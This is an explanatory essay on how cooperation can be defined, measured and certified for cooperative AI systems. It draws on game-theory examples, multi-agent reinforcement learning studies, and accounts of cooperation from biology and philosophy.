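# Defining and measuring cooperation in order to build and certify cooperative AI systems

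## What is a cooperation problem, and who needs cooperation defined?

Cooperation, in everyday use, means behaviour that serves the good of a group. It has become a design goal for artificial intelligence because AI systems increasingly act alongside people and one another. They share roads, write software in teams and bargain on behalf of their owners. The research field concerned with this is called cooperative AI, and it takes most of its concepts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose. A cooperation problem is, roughly, such a situation in which all the parties could do better than they probably will if each considers only its own interests. This definition is good enough for recognising examples, but several groups of people now have to decide whether a particular system cooperated on a particular occasion,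 and for that they need a more precise one.

### Two small games

An agent is a person or machine that chooses actions. Its reward, or payoff, is a number that measures how well things are going by the agent's own standards. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation it might face. "Always take the cheapest offer" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. The focal agent is the one an assessor is examining, and the other agents present are its co-players.

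The prisoner's dilemma is the standard simple example of a cooperation problem. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gets a player more whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), so two players who follow that reasoning end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950.

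A best response is the strategy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium, as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. He proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, provided that players may randomise. The definition doesn't require an equilibrium to be good for anybody, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is for both players to defect.

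The stag hunt poses a different difficulty. Two hunters can catch a stag together and get 4 each, or either can hunt hare alone and get a guaranteed 3. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other hunts hare gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A player who thinks the partner is 50% likely to hunt stag expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if that chance is above 75%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think the stag hunt is a better model of real cooperation than the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a true prisoner's dilemma, so on their view the "problem" would have no solution.

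To judge how well a group has done, an assessor needs a welfare function, a rule that combines the members' payoffs into one number. The rule could be to add up the payoffs, or to take the smallest one if the assessor cares most about the worst-off member.

| Game | What the players do | Payoffs | Sum | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | One cooperates, one defects | 0, 5 | 5 | 0 |
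| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Stag hunt | One hunts stag, one hare | 0, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt hare | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 |

Both rules rank mutual cooperation highest in the prisoner's dilemma and the joint stag hunt highest in the stag hunt. They give different results when a player cooperates with a defector. Cooperating then raises the sum of the payoffs from 2 to 5, which makes the group better off by one rule, but lowers the smallest payoff from 1 to 0, which makes it worse off by the other. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts stag while the partner hunts hare makes the group worse off by both rules, cutting the sum from 6 to 3 and the smallest payoff from 3 to 0. This result is awkward because textbooks label hunting stag "cooperate".

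### Play that goes on

Most real interactions last more than one round. Tit-for-tat is a policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication about twenty years later.

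A stochastic game is the general model for agents who act repeatedly in a world that changes as they act. At each step the world is in some state *s*, and every agent picks an action. The state and all the agents' actions together determine the reward *r*ᵢ that each agent *i* receives and the probability of moving to each possible next state. For example, when several boats fish one lake, the state is the number of fish left, and each boat's catch today affects what all of them can catch tomorrow.

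If the co-players keep their policies fixed, the focal agent can treat them as part of its environment. The game then reduces to a Markov decision process, which is the same model with a single agent choosing. The best policy in that process is the focal agent's best response in the original game. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) uses this reduction to compare an agent's behaviour with what a self-interested agent would have done.

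The repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat is small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, one where tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. The focal agent's current move determines the next state, because tit-for-tat copies it. If there is a nine in ten chance of another round after each one, an agent that always cooperates can expect a total of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. One that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after, for an expected total of 14. One that alternates, defecting first, gets about 26. So an agent that maximizes only its own score does best by cooperating every time. If the chance of another round is below two in three, at least some defection scores higher.

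### Where cooperation is possible

How much room there is for cooperation depends on how far the agents' interests agree. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the paper that set out cooperative AI as a research programme, arranges games along a line from pure common interest to pure conflict. In games of pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too, as in a team that shares a single score. The familiar case of pure conflict is a zero-sum game such as chess, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no joint gain is possible. Games between these two extremes are called mixed-motive.

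The prisoner's dilemma is mixed-motive and a social dilemma, meaning that each player does better by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. The stag hunt is a milder case. Its players agree about the best outcome and conflict only over who should be left hunting the stag alone, so doubt about each other is a bigger obstacle to cooperation than temptation.

Pure conflict, as in chess and Go, is relatively rare. Two players with two moves each, ranking the four outcomes from best to worst, can face 144 different games, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the players have some common interest in the great majority of them. Yet when they looked at which multi-agent papers different fields cite, they found that 10 to 15 per cent of such citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning went to work on conflict, against 2 per cent in economics. The figures are rough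 because they sorted the papers by keyword, but the gap is large.

"Cooperative game theory" is the study of binding agreements, not of cooperative behaviour, and the name often misleads newcomers. Nash used "cooperative game" for a situation in which players can form coalitions that an umpire will enforce. The lecture notes *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) explain that players in a non-cooperative game may talk and make a plan beforehand, but each will keep to the plan only if doing so is rational when the time comes. Both games in the table are non-cooperative in this technical sense, as are most settings in which people ask whether an AI system is cooperative.

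### A working definition and its gaps

Much of the field starts from the definition in the opening line of Dafoe and colleagues, which describes problems of cooperation as those in which "agents seek ways to jointly improve their welfare". They add that the problem is relatively well defined and unambiguous for any given situation and set of agents. That is probably fair for their purpose, which is to mark out a field of research. It is much less fair for sorting individual acts into cooperative and uncooperative ones, as the two small games show.

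The definition leaves open whose welfare counts. To "jointly improve their welfare" most naturally means that every agent gains, but the paper's introduction refers to improving "joint welfare", which could be a total that rises while somebody loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving from mutual defection to one player cooperating alone raises the total from 2 to 5 but lowers the cooperator's payoff from 1 to 0, so it is an improvement only if the total is what matters. Someone also has to choose which agents to count. Two shops that agree to keep prices high improve their own joint welfare, but not their customers'. The paper does discuss collusion and exclusion as possible harms of cooperative skill. It also takes the agents' preferences as given, so improving their welfare means giving them more of whatever they already want.

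An improvement must also be measured against a baseline. Two hunters who catch a stag each get a payoff 1 higher than if both had hunted hare. If the baseline is instead what a selfish hunter would have done with a partner who was sure to hunt stag, then hunting stag improves nothing, because the selfish hunter would have hunted stag too. Both baselines are defensible, and the definition does not specify which to use.

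Whether an act seems cooperative can also depend on the time horizon. In any round where tit-for-tat retaliates, it lowers the players' combined payoff, from 6 to 5 if the partner is cooperating again and from 5 to 2 if not. Retaliation looks spiteful if judged on that round alone, but over a long enough horizon it may sustain cooperation, because the prospect of it made steady cooperation the partner's best response in the calculation above.

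Researchers have not settled on a definition of cooperation. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course for newcomers, describes a formal definition of a cooperative agent as "tricky" and "an ongoing area of research", then asks students to write one. Researchers are also still distinguishing between different things that the word covers. For instance, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) separates an inherent concern for others' welfare from cooperation that depends on conditions under which people can align their own goals and coordinate.

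### Who needs an answer

The designer of a system is the first to need a definition, because training requires a number to increase or decrease. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) proposes training an AI system to minimise its "altruistic regret", which is how far the partner's payoff falls below what it would have been at the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner. In the stag hunt that benchmark is 4 a round, so an agent that left its partner waiting for the stag ten rounds in a row would build up a regret of 40. Choosing this formula means choosing whose welfare matters (the partner's) and what to compare it with. Another designer could make both choices differently and also call the result cooperative.

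Testers have to define what counts as passing. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) defines cooperative intelligence as achieving mutual gains across many environments and sets of co-players, and restricts the test to settings where a focal agent does well if and only if it takes such gains when they arise. This target is workable, but it doesn't resolve the concern in *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* that nobody can apply an experimental result to the real world without understanding what caused the cooperation or defection.

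A buyer who sees an AI assistant advertised as "cooperative" can't tell which of two things the word means, and a wrong guess could cost money. It might mean that the system works well in a team. Buyers can't take that for granted, since *CooperBench* (2026) found that AI agents working together did much worse than a single agent given the same total workload. Or it might mean that the system gives weight to other people's interests, possibly at the buyer's expense. The Cooperative AI Foundation suspects that most people and companies would choose an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first.

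Regulators and the operators of platforms where agents meet are in the hardest position because they did not build the systems. Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes agents from different providers that buy services from one another, share resources and negotiate for users with different goals, on a platform whose designer may have little control over the agents' goals. It warns of results including free-riding, exploitation and collusion. A rule against these needs a definition that an outsider can apply and that a firm cannot satisfy just by picking the version its product meets.

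### Definition, metric and certificate

These people do not all need the same thing. A definition specifies what counts as cooperation. A metric assigns a number to observed behaviour, so that one can compare two systems, or one system before and after training. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a system has a particular property under particular conditions.

*Certifying cooperation* (2026) has an unusually precise definition of cooperation that shows how a definition differs from a metric and a certificate. Its agents move around a grid crossed by coloured laser beams. A cooperative event occurs when an agent blocks a beam of its own colour while an agent of another colour stands further along that beam. A run of play is cooperative if it contains at least one such event. Counting the events per run would turn this yes-or-no definition into a metric. A certificate would also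 have to specify the version of the system, the layouts, the co-players and the count that the assessor considers sufficient.

Each of the three can fail even when the other two look sound. The laser definition refers only to where the agents are, so even a perfectly accurate count would include an agent that wandered into the beam by chance. The definition also has no use outside its grid. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad et al., 2026), a study of teams of language-model agents, defines cooperation as the process by which agents communicate, plan, revise and act to satisfy a task's constraints together, such as being in the right place at the same moment. This definition applies more widely, but it presupposes a shared task, which two strangers haggling over a price do not have. A certificate based on either definition could be honest and correctly measured, and still not help someone who wants to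 know how a purchasing agent will treat its suppliers.

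## What goes wrong when cooperation is left undefined?

According to Barnett and colleagues, researchers often take an "I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" approach to cooperation, and the existing formal definitions lead to confusions, wrong conclusions and category errors, which apply a term to the wrong type of thing, as in asking what colour a number is. The problem with the formal definitions is more surprising, since a precise definition should be more reliable than judging by eye.

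Their abstract cites four works here: the doctoral thesis of the machine-learning researcher Jakob Foerster (2018), *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), a 2007 article by the evolutionary biologists West, Griffin and Gardner, and *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* by Zhao and colleagues (2022). It does not match errors to works, so judging the charge means checking how well particular definitions hold up. Leibo and colleagues are a good place to start because they were careful and openly say where they had to draw a line by choice.

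### Apples and wolves

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single named move. Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperation in real social dilemmas takes many steps, which makes it a property of policies, and that it may come in degrees. To study this, they built two games in which agents learned by trial and error, each trying to increase only its own reward.

In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and reappear after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and anyone it hits twice drops out of the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers treated frequent firing as defection and measured it by dividing each player's shots by the time both players were in the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often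 when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. The wolves found two ways to score well on this measure. Sometimes they met first and hunted together, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other before striking.

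To check that these games are social dilemmas, the researchers had to turn them into payoff tables like that of the prisoner's dilemma, which required labelling some policies "cooperate" and others "defect". Their formal definition labels a policy cooperative if its aggressiveness is below one cut-off and defecting if it is above another, so a policy in between can go unlabelled. In practice, they sorted policies by the environment that had produced them. In Gathering, they treated policies learned where apples were plentiful and removals short as cooperative, and policies learned where apples were scarce and removals long as defecting.

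They then drew policies from both groups, had them play each other for 1,000 steps, entered the rewards in the matching cells of a table, and repeated this until the averages settled. In the table, *R* is what each of two cooperators gets, and *P* is what each of two defectors gets. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets *S* and the defector gets *T*. (In the prisoner's dilemma above, *R*, *P*, *S* and *T* are 3, 1, 0 and 5.) The game counts as a social dilemma if *R* is greater than both *P* and *S*, if 2*R* is greater than *T* + *S*, and if there is a reason to defect, which can be greed (*T* is greater than *R*) or fear (*P* is greater than *S*).

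Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. A peaceful player did worst against an aggressive one because it never had the apples to itself, while two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. In chicken, the worst outcome is for both players to defect.

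### What the labels pick up

This procedure was an advance on naming moves, but its labels are easy to over-interpret because a count of shots ignores what each shot does and what prompted it. A player's score goes up when it fires into an empty corner, even though this harms nobody. The score also goes up for a player that fires only at someone who has just fired at it, although this is very similar to tit-for-tat, which most people regard as a model of cooperation.

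Low aggression can also reflect a lack of skill. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They attribute this to what is difficult to learn in each game, which is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. If they are right, some agents in Gathering were peaceful because they had not learned to fight. Someone who bought such an agent because it seemed peaceful might find that the next, larger version is more aggressive.

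Whether a policy labeled "cooperate" sacrifices anything depends on the environment, and a label attached to the policy doesn't show this. When apples in Gathering reappear faster than one player can pick them, a selfish player has no reason to remove its rival, and the agents did leave each other alone in those conditions. The policies labeled "cooperate" came from the environments closest to this, where agents that cared only about their own reward had learned them. Where apples are scarce, the same policy does give something up by not firing. This doesn't affect the payoff tables, which record what happens when the two groups meet. It is a problem only if someone reads "cooperative" as a description of the agent's character.

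The paper's main point was that two games with the same kind of table can still behave differently. Gathering and Wolfpack can both yield a prisoner's dilemma and yet respond in opposite ways to a change such as a larger network.

### Judging a partner by the value of what it does

A few months later, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) took a different approach in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. They wanted an agent that could play something like tit-for-tat in a game where no single move is labelled "cooperate". They too treated cooperation and defection as sequences of choices. Their agent first learns two policies by playing against copies of itself. The cooperative policy maximises the sum of both players' payoffs, and the safe policy, which they call defection, is what selfish training produces.

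During play, the agent compares what its partner did with what the cooperative policy would have had the partner do, and estimates how much the partner gained by the difference. This gain is the partner's debit:

*d* = *Q*(*s*, what the partner did) − *Q*(*s*, what the cooperative policy prescribes)

Here *Q* is the total future reward the partner can expect after making a given move in state *s*, if both players cooperate from then on. The agent cooperates until the debits reach a threshold. It then switches to the safe policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and returns to cooperation. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a partner that defects once gains 2 (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection (1 instead of 3). One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so the agent needs two.

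Because the agent looks at value, it accepts a partner that reaches the same result by an unfamiliar path. This flexibility was an important part of why the method worked in experiments with a coin-collecting game and a modified Atari game. The method also handles cases where "defection" isn't hostile. In a trading relationship, for example, the safe policy may simply be to stop trading with that partner.

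Lerer and Peysakhovich measure a cooperative result by the sum of the players' payoffs. They defend this choice as natural for the symmetric games they study, but note that people also care about how the total is divided. They also assume that all cooperative policies are compatible with each other and split the total in the same way. Without that assumption, they say, the agents have to solve a coordination problem as well as the cooperation problem.

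### Building the definition into the reward

Rewarding every member of a group whenever one of them succeeds may not let a builder avoid these questions. Zhao and colleagues found that sharing rewards undermines coordinated hunting, which is also the title of their paper. One reason may be that a predator rewarded for its companions' catch has less reason to run. Wolfpack limits this free-riding by rewarding a wolf only if it is near the prey at the moment of capture.

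The evidence on sharing rewards is mixed. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues had one, two or three predators chase a single prey under fifteen conditions. They varied whether the predators were faster than the prey, equally fast or slower, and, in groups, whether every predator was rewarded for a catch or only the one that made it. Sharing the reward made a difference to the success rate and the length of the hunt when there were two predators, but three did about as well without it.

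In the published peer review, one reviewer saw a "significant problem" in the three-predator result, because it was hard to imagine how "cooperation" could apply without a shared reward. Tsutsui and colleagues replied that the predators caught more prey, and caught it faster, than one would predict from how each hunts alone. They agreed that this suggests "a more limited form of cooperation" and compared it with giant moray eels and groupers, which hunt together but do not share what they catch. The reviewer judged cooperation by how the agents are rewarded, while the researchers judged it by what the agents achieve. Further simulation could not settle which criterion to use, because the two sides did not disagree about what the predators had done.

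A builder who leaves cooperation undefined may choose the wrong training goal. If cooperation means that agents share rewards, then any team trained on shared rewards is cooperative by definition, even if it hunts badly. In Gathering, a designer who penalised every shot would get an agent that never fires, which an agent that does fire could easily exploit. In the payoff tables, the exploited agent receives *S*, the lowest payoff in a prisoner's dilemma.

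### Results that share a name

Loose definitions also make it difficult to combine results across studies, even when the games share a name. In the version of Gathering used in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so the selfish behavior is to pick too many. An agent that stripped every patch bare without firing a shot would seem highly cooperative by Leibo and colleagues' shot count, but its behavior would be ruinous in this version.

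"Social dilemma" has the same problem. The stag hunt is a social dilemma by the inequalities above, because fear of hunting stag alone is a sufficient reason to hunt hare. But Lerer and Peysakhovich define a social dilemma as a game in which no cooperative policies form an equilibrium. The one-shot stag hunt doesn't meet that definition, because two players who both hunt stag maximise the sum of payoffs and neither gains by switching. A claim that a method "solves social dilemmas" could therefore be true under one definition and untested under the other.

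General lessons about cooperation also transfer poorly between settings. For example, whether patience promotes cooperation depends on what the researcher counts as defection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, giving more weight to the future favours cooperation. But in both games that Leibo and colleagues studied, agents that valued the future more defected more readily. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival benefits an agent only later, when it can collect apples without competition.

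New measures of cooperation are still appearing. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes scoring an agent by how its actions affect its teammates' "instrumental empowerment", which is roughly how well placed they are to succeed. An agent that opens a path for a teammate would get credit under this score even if the teammate doesn't take the path, but would get none under a measure based only on final payoffs. Both are worth measuring, but they are different quantities, so it would make no sense to average the two scores or use them to rank agents from different papers.

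### Two cooperators who get nothing

Builders, like researchers, can define cooperation differently. If they put different definitions into their agents, the agents can fail to cooperate even though each is cooperative by its own standard. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Two agents must each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. The table below adds a third possible agreement, in which both agents follow the result of a coin toss they can both see.

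| What the agents do | First agent | Second agent | Sum | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Toss a coin (average payoffs) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent built to maximise the sum of the payoffs chooses A, while one built to maximise the smallest payoff chooses B. When they meet, both get 0, the worst result under either rule. A third designer could favour the product of the payoffs, a rule that goes back to Nash's work on bargaining, and so recommend the coin. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases like this, where builders have independently trained agents on conflicting welfare functions.

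Selfishness does not explain this failure, since neither agent could gain by failing to match the other. The disagreement also has limits. A definition can rule out many answers and still leave several reasonable ones. If the agreements on offer were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function would favour the second, since it has a smaller total, more inequality and a poorer worst-off player.

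In an earlier working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues tested what happens when such agents meet. They used Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, with a cooperative policy that maximised either the sum of the agents' payoffs or a welfare function that penalises inequality. They trained each version 40 times and had the agents play the A-or-B game for 100 rounds. When two agents had trained together on the sum, one averaged 3.97 a round and the other 1.01, while pairs trained together on the inequality-averse rule got 2.00 each. Agents from separate training runs with the same rule did almost as well. When an agent trained on the sum played one trained on the inequality-averse rule, both got 0.00.

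Tests can give a builder false reassurance. Each company in the story could test its agent against copies and against agents from a fresh training run, and see nearly perfect scores both times. Neither test would reveal the zero. Testing in the prisoner's dilemma would not reveal the problem either, because the usual welfare functions all favour mutual cooperation there.

Stastny and colleagues saw a worse failure in a harder game, which combines this bargaining problem with a temptation to defect. Their agent sometimes classified its partner's moves as defection and punished them, even though the partner was pursuing its own impartial welfare function. By the punishing agent's criteria, this looks like proper enforcement.

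### Can the definition wait?

There is a serious case for doing the work first and defining cooperation later. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments before anyone had settled what cooperation is. Hughes and colleagues (2018) also needed no agreed definition to build agents whose reward falls when outcomes are unequal. Stastny and colleagues borrowed this idea for their inequality-averse welfare function, which takes the sum of the two players' rewards and subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between their recent rewards. In the A-or-B game, ignoring earlier rounds, A's rewards sum to 5 and differ by 3, so A is worth 5 minus three times the penalty weight. B is worth 4, so it scores higher than A when the weight is above one third. The designer can adjust that weight and observe the results without any theory of what "cooperative" means.

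The method of Lerer and Peysakhovich also suggests that much of the engineering doesn't depend on which definition is chosen. A builder who dislikes the sum of payoffs can replace it with another objective during training and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. *Why another round of prisoner’s dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* suggests evaluating the capabilities and propensities that make up cooperation, instead of staging whole cooperation scenarios.

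These examples show that useful work need not wait for a definition everyone accepts. They are much weaker evidence that a builder can do without any definition. Tit-for-tat's definition came from the rules of the prisoner's dilemma, which name the moves, and the inequality-averse agents had one written into their reward. These local, provisional definitions worked, but the conditions were favourable, at least for tit-for-tat and the first coin game of Lerer and Peysakhovich. In those cases the plausible definitions all favour the same outcome, so it hardly matters which one a builder uses.

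Researchers can also measure cooperation while the disagreement is still open. To compare results across games, Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents under several welfare functions, as a share of the best achievable result, and kept the highest score. If the welfare functions are the sum of the payoffs and the smallest payoff, two agents that both choose B get 4/5 under the sum and 2/2 under the smallest payoff, for a final score of 1. Two agents that both choose A also score 1, and a mismatched pair scores 0. This method doesn't favor any of the welfare functions considered, but researchers still have to choose which ones to include.

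A builder can't avoid the choice by leaving cooperation undefined. The working draft also tried a learning method called LOLA, in which each agent takes account of how its own changes will affect what the other learns. LOLA isn't given a welfare function, yet over 40 training runs of the A-or-B game, almost all the pairs ended up close to one of three results, with payoffs of about (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2). The sum, the product and the inequality-averse rule recommend these three results, respectively, so chance differences between training runs had in effect picked a definition for each pair. When agents from different runs were paired, they averaged 1.30 and 0.70, about half the 2.69 and 1.34 averaged by pairs that had trained together.

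If one company trains all the agents that will ever meet, it can fix a mismatch between their welfare functions itself. Companies whose agents will meet agents trained elsewhere need either an agreement among themselves or agents that can adapt. Stastny and colleagues tried an adaptive agent that carries a list of acceptable welfare functions and switches to another when its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behavior that none of them explains. Coordination then failed only between agents whose lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts both the sum of payoffs and an inequality-averse function will end up following the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else, so leaving the definition open lets the less flexible agent determine which function both follow.

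## What have other disciplines meant by cooperation?

Biologists, philosophers and game theorists have each produced definitions of cooperation precise enough to test, so a builder can start from those. The three groups disagree even about simple cases, mainly because biologists ask why a behaviour exists, philosophers ask what the participants intend, and game theorists ask how much an agent cares about other agents' payoffs.

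### Behaviour that evolved to help

Evolutionary biologists measure costs and benefits in fitness, roughly the number of an individual's offspring that survive to adulthood. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) defines cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual, the recipient, and is "selected for because of its beneficial effect on the recipient". This benefit must be at least part of the reason natural selection favours the behaviour.

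The second half of the definition excludes by-products. Elephants produce dung to get rid of waste, which also benefits the dung beetles that use it, but they would produce dung even if there were no beetles. West and colleagues also imagine two species of bacteria that each feed on the other's waste. Both benefit, but this isn't cooperation. It becomes cooperation if species A evolves to produce more waste because the extra waste helps species B, which then produces more of the waste that A eats.

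West and colleagues define altruism more narrowly than cooperation, as "a behaviour which is costly to the actor and beneficial to the recipient". When both gain, they call the behaviour mutually beneficial. Cooperation includes all altruism, plus mutually beneficial behaviours that are not by-products. Costs and benefits are totalled over a lifetime, so an animal that does a favour today and gets a larger one back next month has not been altruistic. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers named such exchanges "reciprocal altruism", which West and colleagues consider a misnomer. Tit-for-tat is also mutually beneficial when it sustains cooperation.

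Whether an act counts as altruistic also depends on the baseline. Suppose that one of two individuals spends *x* on something that yields 3*x*, which they share equally. The spender gets back 1.5*x*, a gain of 0.5*x*, while its partner gains 1.5*x*. Some biologists call this "weakly altruistic" because the spender falls behind its partner. West and colleagues instead compare the spender's outcome with what it would have had by doing nothing, and conclude that it benefited itself. They use this baseline because whether a gene spreads depends on how its carriers do against the whole breeding population, not just their neighbours. Someone who ranked AI agents by their scores relative to their partners would be using the partner as the baseline, and would mistake a self-interested agent for a self-sacrificing one.

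Biologists define cooperation and related terms in different ways. Some count any behaviour that benefits a recipient as cooperation, which includes an elephant producing dung that a beetle happens to use. Others reserve the word for behaviour that benefits both sides, which excludes altruism. In *Altruism*, Foster (2008) uses "mutualism" for behaviour that benefits both, and counts help as altruism even when it doesn't reduce the actor's fitness. West and colleagues would reserve "mutualism" for cooperation between species.

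### Acting together on purpose

Philosophers usually start from things people do together, such as carrying a table upstairs. Tuomela (1993), in *What is Cooperation?*, separates joint action from "coaction", in which people pursue the same goal without a joint intention. For example, some people see a small bus sliding down a slippery hill and start pushing it back up, and a passer-by joins in. They may all know that everyone is pushing, but the passer-by has not agreed anything with the others. Tuomela treats this as coaction, or at most a very weak kind of joint action.

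Joint action in the full sense requires a "we-intention". Each participant must intend to do their part as part of the joint action, and must believe both that the opportunity to act together will arise and that the participants mutually believe this.

Tuomela then asks separately whether a type of activity is cooperative and whether people are performing it cooperatively. A type of joint action is cooperative if, for some group of agents, it meets two further conditions:

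- Under favourable conditions, the agents get at least as much from doing it together as they would separately, if they could do it separately at all.
- Leaving aside the cost of helping, each participant's own preferences are better satisfied if they help any other participant to do their part well.

Building a house meets both conditions. Chess fails the second, because a player who helps the opponent to play well is more likely to lose. Buying and selling is also a noncooperative type of activity, as are many games in which interests partly conflict. A performance of either type is cooperative only if the participants act on a we-intention and partly because they have a cooperative attitude. Someone with this attitude does their part willingly, accepts a reasonable share of any extra work, and gives help that isn't required unless the burden of helping outweighs the benefit. So two people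 can play chess cooperatively, and workers on a go-slow can build a house uncooperatively. On this account, activities in mixed-motive settings, the main concern of cooperative AI, will often be of a noncooperative type, so only the way people perform them can be cooperative.

In *Cooperation as Joint Action*, Tuomela (2011) distinguishes cooperating to serve individual goals, which may be shared (the I-mode), from acting together as a group (the we-mode). He argues that social science needs both concepts.

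The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a rival account in "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992). According to Hoffman's *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003), the participants respond to one another and are committed both to the joint activity and to supporting each other in it. Ritchie's *Minimal Cooperation and Group Roles* gives Bratman's conditions for two people to intend to do something together. Each intends that they do it, and that they do it because of both their intentions and by way of "meshing subplans". All of this is common knowledge between them. Subplans mesh if the participants can carry them all out. If two people intend to cook dinner together, their subplans mesh if one plans the soup and the other the dessert, but not if they plan different soups for the only pot.

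Bratman also requires that the activity be described in a way that leaves open whether it is cooperative. Hoffman finds this somewhat superfluous, but without it the definition would be circular, because it would explain cooperation as intending to cooperate. A later version of the account, listed in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, adds that the participants' intentions must depend on each other to persist.

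Accounts like these fit two people better than large groups. In *Minimal Cooperation*, Paternotte (2014) objects that most definitions give sufficient but not necessary conditions for cooperation. He mostly weakens the usual requirements on participants' intentions, knowledge and goals, so that his minimal form of cooperation includes mass actions such as demonstrations. But he is stricter about the rationality of cooperating, which he makes part of the definition and other accounts treat as desirable but optional.

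Ritchie drops the requirement for collective intentions altogether. A member of a large legislature may not know who all the other members are, and so can hardly have beliefs about each one's plans. On Ritchie's view, such people can still cooperate minimally by filling roles in an organisation and having a common goal. The philosophical paper *Cooperation* also denies that cooperative activities need shared intentions, and argues that the everyday sense of "cooperation" covers a much wider range of cases.

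### How much an agent cares

Game theorists can describe cooperation without mentioning evolution or beliefs about beliefs. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis in computer science, treats it as the weight that an agent gives to the group's welfare against its own. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the total rewards that two agents can expect, and let *W* be a welfare function that treats them equally. The first agent maximises

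α*W* + (1 − α)*V*₁

where α is between 0 and 1. If *W* is the sum *V*₁ + *V*₂, the formula simplifies to *V*₁ + α*V*₂, so α is what a unit of the other agent's reward is worth to this agent, compared with a unit of its own. Baumann describes α = 0 as full defection and α = 1 as full cooperation.

Baumann wanted to measure the degree of cooperation as a number so that an agent could respond to partial cooperation in kind. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method switches between a fully cooperative policy and a fully defecting one. Baumann's agent would instead estimate its partner's weight and adopt roughly the same weight, perhaps slightly higher to give the partner the benefit of the doubt.

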